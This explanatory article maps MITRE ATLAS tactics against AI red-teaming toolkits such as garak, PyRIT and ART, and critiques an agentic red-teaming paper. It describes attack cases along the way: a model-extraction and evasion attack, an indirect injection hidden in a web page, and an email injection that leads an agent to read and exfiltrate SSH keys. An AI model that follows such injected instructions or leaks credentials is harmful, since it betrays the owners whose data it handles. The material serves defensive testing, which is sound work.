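MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, built ATLAS with Microsoft and others. According to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* by CyberDefenders, a company that trains security analysts, it began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and took its current name in 2021. A *tactic* in ATLAS is an attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a system or staying there. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, and a *case study* describes an attack on a particular system, technique by technique.

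Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, by the security company Expel, gave the same totals in August 2026, and CyberDefenders counted 57 case studies in the May release. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies, so the number of techniques rose by about half in ten months. Much of the new material concerns agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced monthly releases, so a claim to "cover ATLAS" means little without a release number.

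CyberDefenders describes a 2020 case in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that automatically granted cloud resources. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. ART has attacks for both technical steps, extraction and evasion, but it does not cover how an outsider would reach an internal model, which is the kind of question much of ATLAS deals with.

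Each technique also has a maturity level. *Feasible* means researchers have shown it can work, *demonstrated* means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and *realized* means attackers have used it in a real attack. In the 2020 case study, the attackers were Microsoft's own staff, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems. A team with little time could reasonably start with the realized techniques.

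ATLAS itself does not run tests. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE and its partners have written code that imitates some attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. In May 2026, MITRE and its partners were still planning to release the code, with plugins for Caldera, MITRE's software for imitating intruders.

The catalogue can still help a team decide what to test. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. If five routes to a customer database all depend on the agent following instructions in a web page, the team can learn something about all five by testing that step.

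### ATT&CK, OWASP and NIST

ATLAS uses the structure of MITRE ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATT&CK is larger. Its section on company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Fourteen of the ATLAS tactics refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to query or copy a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model.

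The division between the two catalogues is becoming less clear. The October release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI and an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The attacker in that breach used AI as a tool, whereas ATLAS mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications is much shorter and lists broad risks that developers should deal with. Some of these risks exist even without an attacker. For example, an assistant that can delete customers' orders when it only needs to read them has "excessive agency", even if nobody has abused it yet. NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy defines classes of attack so that people use the same words for the same thing.

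The four documents would file the hidden line in the gardening article in different places:

| Catalogue | What it lists | Where the gardening article belongs |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' aims and methods against AI, with cases | Execution: LLM Prompt Injection, indirect form |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Attackers' aims and methods against ordinary systems | Any break-in that let the attacker edit the web page |
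| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications (2025) | Ten risks for developers | LLM01, Prompt Injection |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Classes of attack, with definitions | Indirect prompt injection |

Garak tags its probes with entries from OWASP, AVID, the Common Weakness Enumeration and the EU's AI Act, but not from ATLAS, so a team that reports its results in ATLAS terms has to do the matching itself. PyRIT has no technique catalogue of its own, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. It uses the word "technique" for its own attack methods, not for ATLAS entries.

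CyberSecEval sorts its requests for help with cyberattacks by ATT&CK category, which can mislead someone filling in a coverage chart. A request about hiding an intrusion tests whether the model will help attack somebody else, not how well the system the model runs in would withstand an intruder.

ATLAS has techniques for all four of ART's main threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. NIST's taxonomy has classes for evasion and poisoning, and it groups extraction and inference under privacy attacks. ART's main threats therefore don't need a translation table.

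### The gaps, tactic by tactic

This table follows the order of the ATLAS matrix. The counts add up to 111 instead of 101 because eight techniques serve more than one tactic.

| ATLAS tactic | Techniques | What the four toolkits can test |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 8 | Nothing |
| Resource Development | 10 | Nothing |
| Initial Access | 7 | Evasion, where a classifier guards the way in (ART) |
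| AI Model Access | 4 | Nothing; the tester already has access |
| Execution | 6 | Prompt injection (garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval); misuse of an agent's tools, judged from text (garak) |
| Persistence | 9 | Poisoned training data (ART); planted documents (PyRIT) |
| Privilege Escalation | 4 | Jailbreaks (garak, PyRIT), but not real accounts or permissions |
| Defense Evasion | 15 | Jailbreaks and disguised prompts (garak, PyRIT); evasion of classifiers (ART) |
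| Credential Access | 7 | Only what a tester writes as a PyRIT objective |
| Discovery | 9 | Finding system prompts, invented package names and an agent's tools (garak) |
| Lateral Movement | 3 | Misuse of an agent's tools, judged from text (garak) |
| Collection | 4 | Only what a tester writes as a PyRIT objective |
| AI Attack Staging | 6 | Altered inputs, substitute models and backdoors (ART) |
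| Command and Control | 4 | Nothing |
| Exfiltration | 6 | Leaks through answers (garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval); extraction and inference (ART) |
| Impact | 9 | Wrong classifications (ART); harmful answers (garak, PyRIT) |

Four tactics have no tests, and coverage of two more depends on the tester's own objectives. Coverage of the other ten is thinner than it looks in the table. For example, three toolkits have an entry for Defense Evasion, but their tests mainly cover three of its 15 techniques. A product could pass all of those tests and still be vulnerable to another evasion technique, such as tampering with a user's chat history.

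The four toolkits can't test Reconnaissance because it usually involves no contact with the model. An attacker might read a company's technical blog to find out which open model it has adapted, then practise on their own copy. One Resource Development technique is obtaining ready-made software for attacking AI, and free toolkits like these are available to attackers as well as testers.

AI Model Access is missing for a simpler reason, which is that the tester already has access. A garak user, for example, supplies a key for the target before the scan begins. A conventional security test would check whether a stranger could get that key or copy the model's weights from badly protected storage.

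MITRE doesn't expect AI red teaming to address everything, so some of these gaps are not shortcomings of the toolkits. Its data lists "AI Red Team" as a mitigation for 16 techniques, none of which belongs to Reconnaissance, Resource Development, AI Model Access, Credential Access, Discovery, Collection or Command and Control. Other mitigations apply to those tactics, such as stricter permissions and better logs.

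The 16 techniques are therefore a fairer yardstick than all 101. The four toolkits between them have direct tests for eight:

- evasion
- poisoned training data
- extraction and inference through queries
- prompt injection
- jailbreaks
- disguised prompts
- disclosure of the system prompt
- other data leakage

The first three depend on ART and so apply to conventional models. A team with only a chatbot is left with five.

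Four more techniques get partial tests. ART can plant a backdoor through training data, but it does not check whether someone could swap the stored model for another. PyRIT can put a document into an application's store, but it does not measure retrieval separately. Garak's agent probe judges tool misuse from the agent's replies. PyRIT's published memory-poisoning tests only tell the model about a false memory.

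The toolkits offer little or nothing for the last four: a compromised supply chain, an overloaded service, requests designed to run up the owner's bill, and unauthorised changes to an agent's configuration. These would be serious failures in a commercial product. To test the supply chain, MITRE recommends bringing in a controlled, untrusted package or model through the organisation's normal route to see whether anyone stops it. This tests the people who approve software and the systems that scan it, which a collection of prompts cannot do.

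The email attack that leaked SSH keys shows how the tactics fit together. The attacker has to write a message that the search will find (Resource Development) and get it into the mailbox (Initial Access). The model then follows the instructions in the message (Execution), and the agent reads the keys (Credential Access) and sends them out (Exfiltration). Garak's tests with hidden instructions cover the Execution step. Denying the agent access to the keys could prevent the theft even if the model fails those tests, so the owner should probably do it whatever the result that day.

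### Why a tagged test does not prove coverage

An ATLAS number beside a test shows only what kind of test someone meant to run, so a report that lists these numbers can look more thorough than it is. For instance, ATLAS divides prompt injection into three sub-techniques: direct, indirect, and triggered, in which a later action or event activates a dormant instruction. A report could mark prompt injection as passed because a product resisted 1,000 direct injections, even if nobody tested the other two kinds.

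Assigning a technique to a tactic is partly a matter of judgement. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* entry describes the technique as a possible "initial access vector", but the July 2026 matrix lists it under Execution. Whether a chart coloured by tactic showed a gap under Initial Access would depend on which of the two its maker had followed.

Automatic tagging also introduces mistakes. Dreadnode, which sells an AI security platform, tags each finding by the attacker's goal and the type of attack. Its paper *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* lists AML.T0049 as the ATLAS number for supply-chain compromise, but the correct number is AML.T0010. AML.T0049 is the exploitation of a public-facing application, so a customer who relied on that tag would record the wrong technique as tested.

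Conventional security teams have had the same trouble with ATT&CK. A study of 144 detection rules, summarised in MITRE's *Blog Posts*, found that mapping rules to techniques did not by itself show how deep or how good the coverage was. A rule that catches one old version of an attack gets the same tag as a rule that catches most versions. In AI tests, the judge may also be wrong about whether the attack worked.

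A more accurate chart would have at least three states for each sub-technique: untested, tested with no success found, and tested with a success. It would also list the target of each test, since resistance measured on a bare model should not count as a result for an application that reads email.

### Standalone tools and what each does better

Promptfoo suits developers who want to test an application during development. They describe the tests in a configuration file, plugins generate the attacks, and Promptfoo grades the answers, according to Dreadnode's paper. Dreadnode competes with Promptfoo, but this part of its description is neutral. The same file can hold ordinary tests as well as attacks. The supermarket's developers could check that the assistant still gives a soup recipe and still declines to write a limerick about trains. If a new filter blocks the recipe as well as the limerick,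 they can find the problem before customers do.

PyRIT can do the same with custom objectives and RAMPART, its companion for engineers. Promptfoo needs less programming for a routine check, but PyRIT gives a specialist more control over a long attack.

Giskard, from the French company of the same name, builds tests from a description of the application. Given "a help desk for museum visitors", a language model can draft requirements and questions about tickets and opening hours, which no fixed list of jailbreaks would include. This helps a team that doesn't know where to start. But the model can invent requirements, as it did in the Fujitsu comparison, so someone who knows the product should read them before the scan.

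HarmBench, published in 2024 by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, lets researchers compare attacks and defences using a fixed set of harmful requests and a common way of judging the answers. If a new defence lowers the success rate of one attack from 40% to 5%, a researcher can run other attacks on the same requests to see whether the defence works in general or only against the attack it was designed for. PyRIT includes requests from HarmBench but doesn't impose the same experimental setup. HarmBench's requests and scores reveal little about a particular company's chatbot.

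AgentDojo fills the most important gap in agent testing. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released it in 2024 with simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat tools. The agent gets a legitimate task, such as paying a bill, but the data its tools return contains an attacker's hidden instruction. Code then checks the simulated environment, not the agent's summary, to see whether the agent paid the right person and whether it also did what the attacker wanted.

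AgentDojo measures usefulness as well as security, which matters for the same reason as CyberSecEval's false refusal rate. If a defence cuts successful attacks from 30% to 2% but also cuts completed tasks from 80% to 20%, few customers would want it. AgentDojo is limited because it uses simulated tools instead of the team's own and doesn't test retrieval.

Dioptra, from NIST, manages experiments by recording the models, data, settings and results, so that several people can run variations and later work out what produced a given number. This would help a laboratory testing ten defences against ten attacks on an image classifier, where separate ART scripts soon become confusing. It would be more than a small company needs to find out whether its chatbot leaks its system prompt.

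| Job | Tool to consider first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck an application after each change | Promptfoo | Attacks and ordinary tests in one configuration |
| Draft tests for an unfamiliar product | Giskard | Works from a description |
| Compare attacks or defences | HarmBench | Common requests and judging |
| See what an attacked agent does | AgentDojo | Checks the results of tool calls |
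| Keep a large set of experiments in order | Dioptra | Records inputs, settings and results |

None of these tools would detect that a company's model files are in a public folder, so teams still need people to test networks, accounts and software supply chains. Teams should also check a tool's owner and latest release before depending on it, because security flaws can go unfixed when maintenance slows, as they have in ART.

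### An agent that composes the tests

Using several tools takes extra work because each has its own settings, output and way of counting. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, from May 2026, proposes handing this work to an AI agent. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks an attack, writes a Python script, runs it against the target, collects the scores and sends the results to a dashboard. The user can then ask for a different attack without setting up the target again.

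The three authors, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, work at Dreadnode. The agent's underlying code library is open source, but using the agent requires access to the company's platform, and customers pay for computing and storage. The authors therefore benefit if readers conclude that older toolkits are too laborious. They also know those toolkits well. Dheekonda helped write both PyRIT and Counterfit.

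Their main evidence is a test of Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025. The agent ran 674 attacks in pursuit of 68 harmful or discriminatory goals, which took 7,727 trials and about three hours. Nobody wrote any code. The reported attack success rate was 85%, but the paper's own classification of the outcomes gives a different picture:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
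| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by 674. Only 421 attacks led to full or partial compliance, so at least 152 of the findings must have been refusals. The paper also lists exactly 152 low-severity findings, which suggests that the platform gave some refusals a low score and that these were then included as successes in the headline rate. A rate of about 60% for full jailbreaks would still be a poor result for Llama Scout, but it is far below 85%, and anyone comparing the 85% with a garak or PyRIT score would be badly misled.

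The paper gives rates of 100% for two of the three attack methods and 96% for the third. The overall rate of 85% must measure something different, because an overall rate cannot be lower than every rate that goes into it. The rates by method may count a goal as achieved if any version of the attack worked, which would be another effect of repeated attempts.

The study ran only 674 attacks, although three attack methods, five ways of altering the prompt and 68 goals make 1,020 combinations. Unless the agent divided the goals evenly, some methods may have faced easier ones. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the answers, which garak's developers advise against. The study also had no baseline of plain requests. Even in the "no transform" condition, the attack method rewrote the request, so that condition's 80% success rate doesn't measure how Llama Scout responds to direct requests.

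The claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours has even less evidence. The three hours were measured, but no human team did the same job with PyRIT or garak for comparison. The paper acknowledges that the agent's choice of attacks was not compared with an expert's. It also says that full assessments take days in the authors' own practice, but gives no figures.

They also cite an earlier study, co-written by Pearce and Landers, of 214,271 attempts on 30 hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The gap is plausible, but people who know how to automate an attack may also be better at attacking, and the challenges did not test whether an agent could plan the work. The best reason to take the idea seriously is probably that coding agents in 2026 can handle much harder programming than connecting an attack to a scorer.

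The agent does not yet fill many of the gaps in the ATLAS table. Dreadnode advertises more than 45 attacks, including four on conventional models, and the library also contains attacks on agents' tools. The Llama Scout study used neither kind. Its results have two ATLAS tags, for direct prompt injection and jailbreaks, which garak and PyRIT already test.
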